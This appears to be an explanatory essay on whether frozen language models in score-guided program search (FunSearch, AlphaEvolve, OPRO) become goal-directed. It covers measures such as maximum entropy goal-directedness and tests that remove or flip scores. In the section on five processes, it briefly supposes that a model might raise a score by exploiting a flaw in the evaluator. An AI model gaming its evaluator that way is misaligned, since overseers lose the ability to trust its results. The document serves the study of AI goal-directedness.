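# Does showing a frozen language model its past scores make it goal-directed?

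## What does the proposer see of the scores?

In LLM-guided program search, a large language model writes a program, an automatic test runs it and scores how well it works, and the better programs go back into the model's prompt (the text it receives) as material for the next attempt. This cycle may repeat a few hundred times or a million.

This cycle has produced new mathematical results. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The best earlier set had 496. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. *Large Language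 Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar cycle called OPRO, used mostly to search for short instructions that help another language model answer more questions correctly.

In many of these systems, the prompt contains earlier candidates and their scores. The model might use those scores to propose candidates that score higher, in which case it would be doing some of the optimizing itself. Or the ordinary code that decides which candidates to keep might do all of it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the prompt contains.

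### One turn of the loop

The proposer is the language model that writes new candidates. The evaluator is a fixed program that runs a candidate and returns its score, which papers also call fitness or reward. The rest of the system is the loop, ordinary code that stores candidates, picks some of them, builds prompts and calls the evaluator. A parent is an earlier candidate that the loop gives the proposer to improve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, compares this process to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations.

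Take bin packing, one of the problems in the FunSearch paper. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, each has to go into a bin at once, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. People write the frame of the program. The search varies one small function, which gives each bin a priority for the incoming item. A single turn goes like this:

1. The loop selects one or more parents from its database, with a preference for high scorers.
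2. It pastes them into a prompt, along with whatever else the designers chose to show.
3. The proposer receives the prompt and writes a new function, or an edit to a parent.
4. The evaluator runs the resulting program on test items and returns a score. FunSearch throws out programs that run too long or give invalid output.
5. The loop stores the new program with its score, and a later turn may pick it as a parent.

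The language model does only step 3. Novikov and colleagues show the core of AlphaEvolve in six lines of code, one of which calls the model.

The score does a lot of work in step 1, before any language model is involved. FunSearch splits its database into "islands", populations that evolve separately. To build a prompt, the loop picks an island at random. Within the island it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and it picks group *i* with probability

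P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strict the choice is. At T = 1, a group one point ahead of another comes up about 2.7 times as often. At T = 0.5 it comes up about 7.4 times as often. Romera-Paredes and colleagues let T fall as an island fills and then reset it:

T = T₀ · (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are constants. Selection is arithmetic on scores, and it gets greedier over N programs, then relaxes. Within a group, the loop prefers shorter programs. Every four hours it also wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island.

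### Learning with fixed weights

A language model's output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set by training), its prompt, and some randomness in the choice of each word. A frozen model's weights stay the same throughout the search, so the same prompt gives the same range of likely answers on the first call and the millionth. If the proposals get better over a run, the changing prompts must be the cause.

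Examples in a prompt can change how a frozen model behaves, but only while they remain in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, most models will supply the French.

In-context reinforcement learning is a harder case. The prompt holds past attempts, good and bad, each with the reward it earned. Later attempts earn more as this record grows, again with fixed weights. Nobody supplies a correct answer to imitate, so the rewards are the only guide to which attempts are worth staying close to.

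Under that definition, program search can look like in-context reinforcement learning even if the model ignores its scores. Scores rise over a run as past attempts accumulate in the prompts, but the loop also filters the attempts throughout, and this filtering could account for the rise. A stricter concept is the in-context optimizer, a model that uses the scores in its prompt to produce candidates that score higher than the ones it would produce without those scores. Testing for this requires removing the scores, which can enter a prompt by more than one route.

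### Four channels

Here is an invented prompt for the bin-packing problem. Suppose that the database holds forty programs and the loop has picked three.

Each function gives a bin a priority for the incoming item. The functions are ordered from worst to best, and a function's score is the percentage of bin space filled.

# score: 81
def priority_a(item, space):
    return 0

# score: 88
def priority_b(item, space):
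    return item - space

# score: 90
def priority_c(item, space):
    gap = space - item
    return 100 if gap < 2 else gap

Write priority_d. It should score higher than all of these.
```

Function a treats all bins alike. Function b picks the bin where the item fits most tightly. Function c picks a very tight fit when there is one and otherwise leaves plenty of room. Several of FunSearch's own bin-packing programs use roughly this strategy.

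Selection is the easiest channel to overlook because it leaves no visible mark. The three functions in the prompt were chosen over the other thirty-seven because they scored well, so the scores would still shape the prompt even if every number and English sentence were removed. A proposer that knew nothing about scores and only wrote something similar to the functions it was shown would probably do better with these three than with three drawn at random.

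The order adds a ranking, with c above b and b above a, but doesn't show how far apart they are. Order may also matter for a reason unrelated to quality. Yang and colleagues suspect that the text nearest the end of a prompt influences the answer most.

Printing the numbers reveals the margins between them. Going from a to b gained seven points and going from b to c gained two, which suggests that attention to the gap was the big step and that c is a refinement. Because the score is a percentage, a careful reader can also tell that it can rise by at most ten more points. These inferences depend on the line that explains the number, because if the score counted wasted bins, 90 would be the worst result of the three.

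Finally, the prompt includes an instruction to improve. This instruction can work without a score in the prompt, since a programmer who has never seen a benchmark result can still follow the request "write a better version of this function". It can also refer to the score, as it does here, and make it the target.

Deleting the three "score" comments removes only one of the four ways the proposer gets information about scores. If performance hardly drops, the proposer may not use scores, or the ranking may already have provided most of the information it could use.

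### What three real prompts contain

FunSearch's prompt gives the model the least information about scores. The loop samples two programs from one island, sorts them by score, and renames the functions, so that in the 512-point problem the weaker one becomes `priority_v0` and the stronger one `priority_v1`. It then adds the header of `priority_v2` and leaves the body for the model to write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues specify this construction down to which other functions the loop removes, and their specification includes no printed score. Novikov and colleagues, who call FunSearch their previous agent, also describe its context as containing only previous solutions.

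FunSearch relies on selection and order, and the version names show the order. Google DeepMind (2023) said the model is asked to generate "an even better" program. The form of the code conveys much of that request. A code model's training data contain many files in which version 2 improves on version 1, so the obvious continuation of the prompt is a further improvement. The proposer could respond to that pattern without any information about what the evaluator measures. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that their model makes little use of context about the problem.

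OPRO is at the other extreme. Its prompt for finding instructions begins by explaining that a list of texts with their scores follows, in ascending order, and that higher scores are better. In the printed example, "Let's figure it out!" has a score of 61 and "Let's solve the problem." has 63. The score is the percentage of a fixed sample of training questions that a second language model answers correctly when given the instruction, rounded to a whole number. A few sample questions with their correct answers follow the list, and the prompt ends by asking for a new text that differs from the old ones and "has a score as high as possible".

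All four channels are open here. The loop keeps the 20 best instructions so far in the prompt and drops the rest. When Yang and colleagues use the method to fit a straight line to data, lower values are better, so they reverse the numerical order to keep the best solution last. The proposer sees pairs of coefficients and the error for each pair, but not the formula for the error, because a model that had the formula could often calculate the answer directly. In that task, the printed numbers provide nearly all the information about what to try next. Without the errors, a pair such as (18, 15) looks no better or worse than (17, 18), whereas a programmer can often judge a program by reading it.

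The prompt's wording depends on the model. For the version of PaLM 2-L that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, the prompt puts a score labeled "Precision" before each text and is closer to a pattern for the model to continue.

AlphaEvolve's prompts contain the most kinds of information and vary the most, because users configure them. Every prompt includes several earlier programs from the database and instructions on how to propose changes. Novikov and colleagues list scores among the optional additions, along with the output of running a program, background papers, and extra instructions written by a language model. They give an abridged example of a complete prompt, for a program that trains an image classifier, and it includes the scores.

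The example prompt begins with an instruction to act as an expert software developer and improve the code step by step. It then shows a prior program, introduced as one of those that "performed well on the task at hand". Three scores appear above the code: 0.796 for accuracy, 0.230 for a measure based on the model's loss, and 0.513 for the average of the two. Next comes the current program, which the model is to edit, with scores of 0.862, 0.387 and 0.624. The prompt ends with rules for formatting edits and a request for a new idea to improve the code, inspired by expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning.

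AlphaEvolve's closing request is for better code and doesn't mention the score, whereas OPRO's explicitly makes the score the target. The scores are elsewhere in AlphaEvolve's prompt, but a proposer could answer the request well without looking at them, using general knowledge of how to train image classifiers. The example output is consistent with this. It describes the current network as simple and suggests more layers and a different optimizer, without referring to 0.862 or 0.624. This is weak evidence, since a model can use a number without mentioning it, and the example is there to illustrate a format.

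AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include written feedback. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Context and prompt configuration*, explains that an evaluator may return diagnostic text along with the score, and that the system adds this text to later prompts so that the model can avoid repeating a bug. A proposer can learn much more about what to change from a sentence such as "the program ran out of memory on the largest input" than from a drop from 88 to 81. If a search with written feedback does better than one without it, the improvement may not be due to the score.

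### What stays out of view

The proposer in the basic design has no memory between calls. The programs in the prompt may well be the same model's earlier work, but the model has only their text to go on, as it would with anyone else's code. The calls also don't form a single sequence of attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 samplers in parallel, and OPRO sends the same prompt eight times per step, with the model writing each answer without seeing the other seven.

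The proposer has no control over selection either. It can't retrieve a particular program, protect a promising failure from deletion, or get the score of a variant it chooses. AlphaEvolve is a slight exception when it uses instructions suggested by a language model, because some of the model's suggestions can then reach later prompts. But the loop still keeps those instructions in a database and evolves them much as it evolves programs.

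The proposer's call ends before its output is evaluated. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the states that a candidate passes through, and the language model runs only in the one named "generating". The score can reach the proposer only in a later call, and only if the loop picks that candidate to show. Most candidates are never shown again. A default OPRO run has 200 steps of eight proposals, so it produces up to 1,600 instructions, but any one prompt shows 20. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples and showed two at a time. The proposer therefore gets a small sample of the winners and hardly any record of what failed, which is a poor basis for working out what the evaluator rewards.

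The people who built these systems describe the model's role differently. Yang and colleagues call the language model the optimizer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call theirs a source of diverse programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and say the evolutionary algorithm turns small improvements into discoveries. Scores that rise over a run fit either description. Evolutionary search was improving programs long before language models, with random edits as the only source of new candidates, so the rise by itself doesn't show that the proposer is aiming at anything. It leaves open whether the printed score turns the model into an optimizer or only helps a loop that already optimizes.

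## What would it take for the proposer to count as goal-directed?

A system is goal-directed if a goal predicts its behavior well and the behavior changes appropriately when the goal changes. Rising scores don't establish either for the proposer, because the loop's filtering can raise scores by itself. The evidence has to come from what the model writes when the scores in its prompt change, and how much evidence is enough depends on what one claims about the model.

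### Three claims about the proposer

The weakest claim is that the proposer's output depends on the scores. A researcher can test this by changing only the score of function c in the bin-packing prompt above, from 90 to 40, then sending both prompts many times and checking whether the model tends to write different programs. The test is easy to pass because almost any change to a prompt shifts the output a little. A model that copied the format and wrote "# score: 95" above its own function would pass, even if the function was no better than before.

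A stronger claim is that the proposer aims for a better score within a single call. To support it, a researcher would have to show that the model is an in-context optimizer, meaning that it writes better programs from the same parents with the true scores than without them. The model should also use the numbers according to their meaning. If the prompt lists wasted bins with a note that lower is better, the model should treat 12 as better than 30.

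The strongest claim is that the proposer acts across calls to raise the run's final score. Such a proposer would sometimes write a program that it expects to score worse now, because the program gives later calls something better to build on. Sacrifices like this may well improve the final score, but that doesn't show that the model makes them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws this distinction for learning algorithms in general. An incentive is "present" if a behavior would improve performance, and the learner "pursues" the incentive only if it behaves that way.

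Krueger and colleagues also built a small test for this. An agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so defecting earns more reward in the current round but cooperating raises the reward available in the next. They set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Some algorithms that defected on their own began to cooperate when the researchers added an outer loop that copied successful learners over unsuccessful ones, even though the reward hadn't changed. Selection can therefore produce far-sighted behavior in a learner that is meant to be short-sighted, which is a reason for caution about any system with a selecting loop. The parallel with program search is loose, though, because their outer loop copied weights, while the loop in program search copies only programs.

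For a frozen proposer, the equivalent test would vary how much of the run remains. If the model wrote risky, unusual programs when told that a thousand calls were left, and safe refinements when told that this was the last one, that would be evidence that it was acting for the final score. The evidence would be stronger if the risky programs scored worse at first and their descendants scored better. Without information about the rest of the run, the model has little basis for planning.

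### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Aiming at a score comes in degrees, so a way to measure it would help. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It formalizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

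MEG compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value. MEG is the amount by which the second prediction does better. For a single choice among n options, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ ln π_β(d | x) − ln(1/n) ]

where π is the system's actual policy (the probability that it gives each option), x is what the system observes, d is the option it chooses, and E_π is an average over its actual choices. The predicted policy is

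π_β(d | x) = exp(β · E[U | d, x]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, x])

This has the same form as FunSearch's rule for selecting parents, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 the prediction is random choice, and as β grows, it concentrates on the best option. Taking the maximum over β means a system can count as pursuing the goal without being good at it. "Maximum entropy" refers to how MacDermott and colleagues derive the prediction. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. When a system makes several choices in sequence, they add up the terms for each choice.

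Their own example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats, and one that always does has 0.69. (A nat is a unit of information that uses natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

Now suppose that a proposer chooses among four possible edits to a bin-packing function, and only one of them raises the score. The utility is 1 for that edit and 0 for the others. An experimenter shows the model the same parents with true scores, with no scores, or with flipped scores, where the worst parent gets the highest number and the prompt still says that higher is better. These numbers are invented:

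| What the prompt shows | Probability of the good edit | Probability of each other edit | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.446 |
| No scores | 0.65 | 0.117 | 0.354 |
| Flipped scores | 0.60 | 0.133 | 0.274 |

With true scores, the best prediction gives the good edit a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. The average log probability of the model's choices is 0.70 × ln 0.70 + 0.30 × ln 0.10 = −0.940. Random choice gives ln 0.25 = −1.386. The difference is 0.446.

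A MEG of 0.446 is weaker evidence that the proposer is pursuing the score than it appears, because the proposer has a MEG of 0.354, 79% as much, without seeing any score. The model knows something about packing and can read the code, and what makes code good often raises the score. Showing the true scores adds only 0.092 nats. This difference is the relevant quantity for whether seeing scores makes the model goal-directed, since the level mostly reflects how well the model can program.

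### Where the number can mislead

Under MEG, a system that avoids a goal counts as just as goal-directed as one that pursues it. Suppose the flipped scores misled the proposer so completely that it never picked the good edit and chose evenly among the other three. Its MEG would be ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.288. That is slightly more than the 0.274 of the proposer in the table, which barely changed its behavior and picks the good edit 60% of the time.

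MacDermott and colleagues point this out in a footnote and give a correction, which is to multiply MEG by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_unif[U]

The signed measure is the system's average utility minus the average utility of random choice. Random choice finds the good edit 25% of the time, so the fully fooled proposer gets −0.288 and the proposer in the table still gets 0.274. The paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity, but an experiment that flips scores needs the signed one.

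The result also depends on how the experimenter divides up the options. If they record only whether an edit raises the score, there are two options instead of four. The model behaves as before, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, but MEG drops to 0.082, 0.046 and 0.020. The share that is present without scores falls from 79% to 56%, so the difference depends on the choice of options too. The plain probabilities and the average scores of the programs the model writes don't have this problem, so they are usually better to report.

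A real proposer writes text rather than choosing from a menu, and nearly every random string of characters fails to run. Any model that can write a working function would therefore look extremely goal-directed compared with random text. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. If the utility function can be anything, there is always one that favors exactly the text the model wrote.

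Even with a fixed menu, MEG can change over a run while the model stays the same. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal agent's MEG with respect to the reward fell when they enlarged the target region, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. In a program search, many edits may raise the score early on, but very few do later. If a proposer always found one that did, its MEG would rise simply because such edits had become rarer.

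Choosing the utility function is a harder problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how to tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or wants to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a result only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. A similar ambiguity arises for the proposer, because "raise the score", "write good code" and "write what usually comes after version 1" predict many of the same edits. If one of them has a high MEG, the others often will too.

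This objection seems right about measuring a single level of goal-directedness, but it is less damaging to an experiment in which the candidate goals predict different behavior. For example, if the printed scores favor a program that any programmer would recognize as bad, "raise the printed score" and "write good code" predict different edits. The experimenter can see which prediction fails without knowing the model's one true goal. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, citing work that defines agents in causal terms.

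### Controlling for capability

A proposer could fail to benefit from scores because it can't interpret them or because it doesn't bother to. MEG doesn't distinguish these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to, by defining goal-directedness as the share of its capability that a model actually uses:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

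R is the reward on the task. E[R_full] is the model's expected reward if it fully used the relevant abilities. A weak model that does its best therefore scores 1, while random behavior scores 0. A value above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do.

E[R_full] is hard to find. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues test the model on each part of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and builds the tower. If the model's real tower is shorter than the simulated one, the model measured less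 carefully than it could have.

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The four main tasks used three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the tower task or on the task that combined all the abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the gap could be noise. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

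GD scores also diverged from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so their GD scores were lower. A system prompt telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, and one saying that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its full capability. These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often invented the environment's replies, so the specific results may not hold for current systems.

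To apply this to program search, one would test separately whether the model can interpret the scores. Suppose that, in the invented example, the model picks the right edit 80% of the time when it only has to compare the parents and their scores and say which edit will help. Its GD during the search would be (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.82. If it picked the right edit only 70% of the time on the separate test, its GD would be 1, and the small benefit from scores would reflect limited ability. This assumes that the separate test measures the model's full ability. If the model performs below its ability there too, GD comes out too high.

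Whether the proposer counts as goal-directed also depends on which goal is measured. Everitt and colleagues measure only directedness toward the goal given in the prompt. The only goal in AlphaEvolve's example prompt is better code, so by that standard a model could ignore the scores there and still be goal-directed.

### Looking at training and internal states

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and solving for a policy that does well on it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under the reward-based process divided by its probability under the random one. They estimate this ratio with a classifier that predicts which process produced the policy. If both processes are equally common and the classifier gives a probability P that the policy came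 from the reward-based one, the ratio is P / (1 − P), which is 9 when P is 90% and 1 when P is 50%.

A variant compares policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few steps, with policies for ordinary ones, on the reasoning that sparse rewards require looking further ahead. Xu and Rivera applied this to language models by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on math problems in two ways. One version learned from a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each training sequence, and the other learned from every token. They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. It ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, with the one-token models first, ten-token models next and all-token models last.

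It's a stretch to call this goal-directedness in the language-model case, since predicting one token isn't obviously more like pursuing a distant goal than predicting all of them is. The measure is also of little use for studying the effect of scores in a prompt, because its labels describe how a model was trained, and a frozen proposer's training is the same whether or not the prompt includes scores.

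In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representations while it acted. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to superficial features of the layout.

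The model was less reliable when the grid contained something that looked like a goal. Some grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A proposer could have similar habits, such as adding a cache or a special case because improved versions of programs often have one, whether or not the evaluator rewards it.

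They then trained probes, small networks that read information out of the model's activations, to reconstruct the model's internal picture of the grid. The best type labeled about 70% of squares correctly. Its reconstructions showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but the walls were unclear. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal for the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction matches the model's internal picture, many of the model's mistakes were sensible moves based on a wrong picture of the grid.

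The probes show that the information is in the model, but two results raise doubt about whether the model acts on it. First, at every grid size, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which one wouldn't expect if the model were using the reconstruction. The researchers attribute this to forcing an imprecise location into a single square. The fit improves when they allow several candidate squares, though that also makes it easier for a move to count as right. Second, when they altered the activations in a single layer at the probed positions, the model's behavior didn't change.

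If the proposer has open weights, researchers could train a probe to predict the score of the program it is about to write. If the model consistently wrote programs that it represented as high-scoring, and altering that representation changed what it wrote, this would be much stronger evidence that it aims for high scores than behavior alone. If the probe were accurate but altering the representation had no effect on the programs, the same doubt would remain as in the grid worlds.

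### Remove the score, flip it, or replace the goal

Psychologists have long used two standard experiments to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review, describes both. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. In contingency degradation, the food then starts arriving whether or not the animal presses. In devaluation, pressing still produces food, but the food has lost its value, for example because the animal is already full. A goal-directed animal presses less in both cases, while one acting from habit keeps pressing.

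An experiment can also reverse the link between action and reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had 50 people press keys for coins. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and doing nothing never did. In the test, doing nothing earned coins 90% of the time, so pressing became the worse option. For the two cues tested on the final day, people went from pressing in about nine of every ten one-second windows to fewer than four, and even extensive training didn't make them persist.

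The same logic applies to a proposer, and in some ways the test is cleaner. A frozen model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an experimenter can send it the same parents thousands of times and change only the scores.

The simplest test is to remove the scores from the prompt. If the outputs stay the same, there is no sign that they depend on the scores. If the model writes higher-scoring programs with the true scores than without them, it is an in-context optimizer in at least that setting. But removing the scores also changes the prompt's format, and a prompt full of numbers might lead to more careful work even if the numbers were meaningless.

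Flipping the scores avoids this, because the prompt looks the same and only the information is wrong. A proposer that imitates its parents should do about as well as before, while one that aims at the score should do worse than it does with no scores, because the flipped scores steer it toward worse programs. In the invented example, the good edit falls from 65% without scores to 60% with flipped ones, which suggests that the model does use the numbers but relies mostly on its own knowledge of programming. Another useful test reverses the scale and relabels it, so that "percentage filled, higher is better" becomes "percentage wasted, lower is better". This loses no information, so a model that understands the score should do equally well, but one that merely favors large numbers should do worse.

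Small effects also take many calls to detect. An experimenter needs about 1,400 calls in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level. About 350 per condition are enough to detect a difference between 70% with true scores and 60% with flipped scores. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. In psychology, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when an experiment doesn't devalue the reward enough. Deleting the numbers but leaving the parents sorted by score is a similarly weak change.

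The most demanding test is to change the goal during the run. Suppose the evaluator stops measuring how full the bins are and starts measuring how fast the function runs, and the prompt explains the change. A goal-directed proposer should start writing faster functions on the next call, while one that mainly continues the pattern in its prompt should keep refining the packing rule, because the parent functions it sees were all selected for packing well.

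*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with language models managing a simulated stock portfolio. A model spent 15 steps maximizing profit. The researchers then changed the goal in its instructions to minimizing emissions, left its earlier actions in the context, and let it continue for ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models they tested reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched.

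In another experiment, Menon and colleagues gave models the history of a weaker model that had drifted from its instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had stuck to the goal when they ran the simulation themselves, but they drifted too when given this history. Past behavior in the context can therefore outweigh a stated goal, even for a model that otherwise follows the goal well.

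In program search, the informative calls are the ones right after the stated goal changes to speed, while the prompts still show parents selected for the old goal. If the loop also starts selecting parents for speed, the prompts will soon fill up with fast programs, and a proposer that only imitates will write fast programs too. The experimenter can get more informative calls by holding the parents fixed.

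## How could a score in the prompt change the next program?

A proposer might use the scores in its prompt to work out which parts of the earlier programs helped, or it might continue a pattern that happens to lead to higher scores. A proposer that only continues patterns would stop improving once the pattern led to lower scores. How well "it raises the score" predicts what the proposer will do in a new situation therefore depends on how it uses the scores.

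### Five processes and one history

Suppose the prompt shows four bin-packing programs, from worst to best. Each counts a gap below a set limit as a tight fit, and one also penalizes leaving a medium-sized gap. The scores are invented and again give the percentage of bin space filled.

| Program | Counts as a tight fit | Penalty for medium gaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | gap under 2 | no | 70 |
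| Q | gap under 2 | yes | 78 |
| R | gap under 4 | no | 80 |
| S | gap under 6 | no | 84 |

The prompt ends by asking for a program that scores 95.

The simplest process is copying. The proposer writes a variation on the programs it sees, most likely on S, which is nearest the end of the prompt. It would probably leave out the penalty, because three of the four programs do. Replacing the scores with random numbers would not change what it writes, although the loop's selection could still raise the run's best score.

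A proposer could also continue a trend. The limits go 2, 2, 4, 6, so it writes 8. It doesn't have to treat a high score as desirable, since it could write 8 without seeing any scores. Trend continuation depends on the order of the programs. If the experimenter shuffles them, the proposer should no longer have a trend to follow, and if the best program comes first, it should move toward smaller limits.

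Under score conditioning, the proposer uses the requested score of 95 as a label and writes a program that would plausibly appear under it. This might be a well-known packing method that resembles none of the four. Requesting a lower score should likewise produce a lower-scoring program, so a request for 79 should produce something like Q or R, even though S is better.

Feature inference uses the scores as evidence of which features help. P and Q differ only in the penalty, so the penalty seems to be worth 8 points. P, R and S suggest that a higher limit helps too. The proposer adds the penalty to S and can expect about 92 if the gains are additive. The order is irrelevant here, but individual scores matter a lot. If the experimenter changes only Q's score, from 78 to 62, the penalty should disappear from the proposals, which neither copying nor trend continuation predicts.

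Finally, the proposer may have picked up a habit in earlier training of trying to raise scores. Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding problems, where passing the tests earns reward. A model with a lot of this training might try to raise any score it sees, perhaps even by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. We can't identify the habit from a single proposal, because the model could act on it through feature inference or in some other way. We would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the habit came from that training, only the later version should reliably try to beat S when the prompt just asks for another program in the same style.

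### Copying and continuing a trend

Most edits in real searches stay close to the parent. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyzed 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four search systems, 16 tasks and five language models. A language model sorted the edits into categories, and its labels exactly matched a human's on 74.5% of 200 sampled edits. The searches mostly tuned constants and made local refinements. Changes to a program's architecture, efficiency or outside libraries were rarer but improved the score more often.

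Copying would produce this distribution, but other processes could too. For example, changing the limit from 6 to 8 counts as tuning a constant whether the proposer picked 8 at random, continued the sequence, or reasoned that higher limits had been helping.

There is older evidence that language models can continue a trend of improvement. In one task in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023), models completed sequences of numbers without receiving a reward or being told what the numbers meant. Larger models were better at continuing waves, including waves that kept growing in height and so required numbers beyond any in the prompt.

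They then tried the same idea on a robot arm that had to bring a marker to a cup. They made four worse versions of a successful movement by stopping it 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there. The prompt listed these with their rewards, roughly 70 to 90, followed by the number 100 and the starting position. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, could to some extent write a movement that earned more than 90, a higher reward than any in the prompt.

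Trend continuation is enough to explain this, since the natural next step after 20, 40, 60 and 80 is 100. Score conditioning could also explain it, because the prompt requests a reward of 100. Across 11 cup positions, Mirchandani and colleagues compared prompts with the movements sorted or shuffled, and with or without rewards. They concluded that a visible pattern across the examples was crucial.

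The ability was weaker without such a pattern. The researchers showed models 20 random walks, sorted by reward, in a 9 × 9 grid with a goal in a random place, and the models couldn't immediately write a better one. The researchers then let the models act repeatedly, adding each attempt and its reward to the sorted list and asking for a reward up to 20 points above the best so far. text-davinci-003 consistently found a solution within 50 attempts, while smaller models sometimes repeated the mediocre behavior in the prompt. A similar procedure also produced a way to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth.

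These improvements resemble in-context reinforcement learning, but the procedure kept the highest-reward attempts in the prompt, so some of the improvement came from selection. The grid experiment compared the procedure with random exploration, which used neither selection nor the model. Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the models' choices. In early tests, models seemed to favor whichever action was labeled 0, so the researchers numbered the actions from 1.

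In program search, a trend is most useful early on. Suppose the proposer tries a limit of 8 and it scores 83, just below S. A loop that sorts by score will now show the limits as 2, 2, 4, 8, 6, which no longer form a simple sequence to continue. A proposer that uses feature inference would conclude that the best limit is probably near 6 and change the penalty instead.

### Asking for a high score

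Score conditioning has a precedent in networks built for it. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on records of past behavior in games and simulated control tasks. Each action came with its return, the total reward from that point to the end. The network learned to predict the action from the return, the situation and what had happened before. To get good behavior, a user enters a high return, and the network supplies actions that would plausibly go with it. This approach matched or beat leading methods for learning from recorded data.

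The network does not prefer high returns. A user could ask for a poor return and get poor play, so the goal comes from whoever chooses the number. A language model that works this way would be an in-context optimizer when the prompt asks for a high score, but its goal would be to match the requested score.

Bayes' rule shows what the model needs to know:

P(program | score, prompt) ∝ P(program | prompt) × P(score | program, prompt)

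The first factor on the right is the chance that the proposer writes the program when nobody requests a score. The second is how strongly the model associates the requested score with that program.

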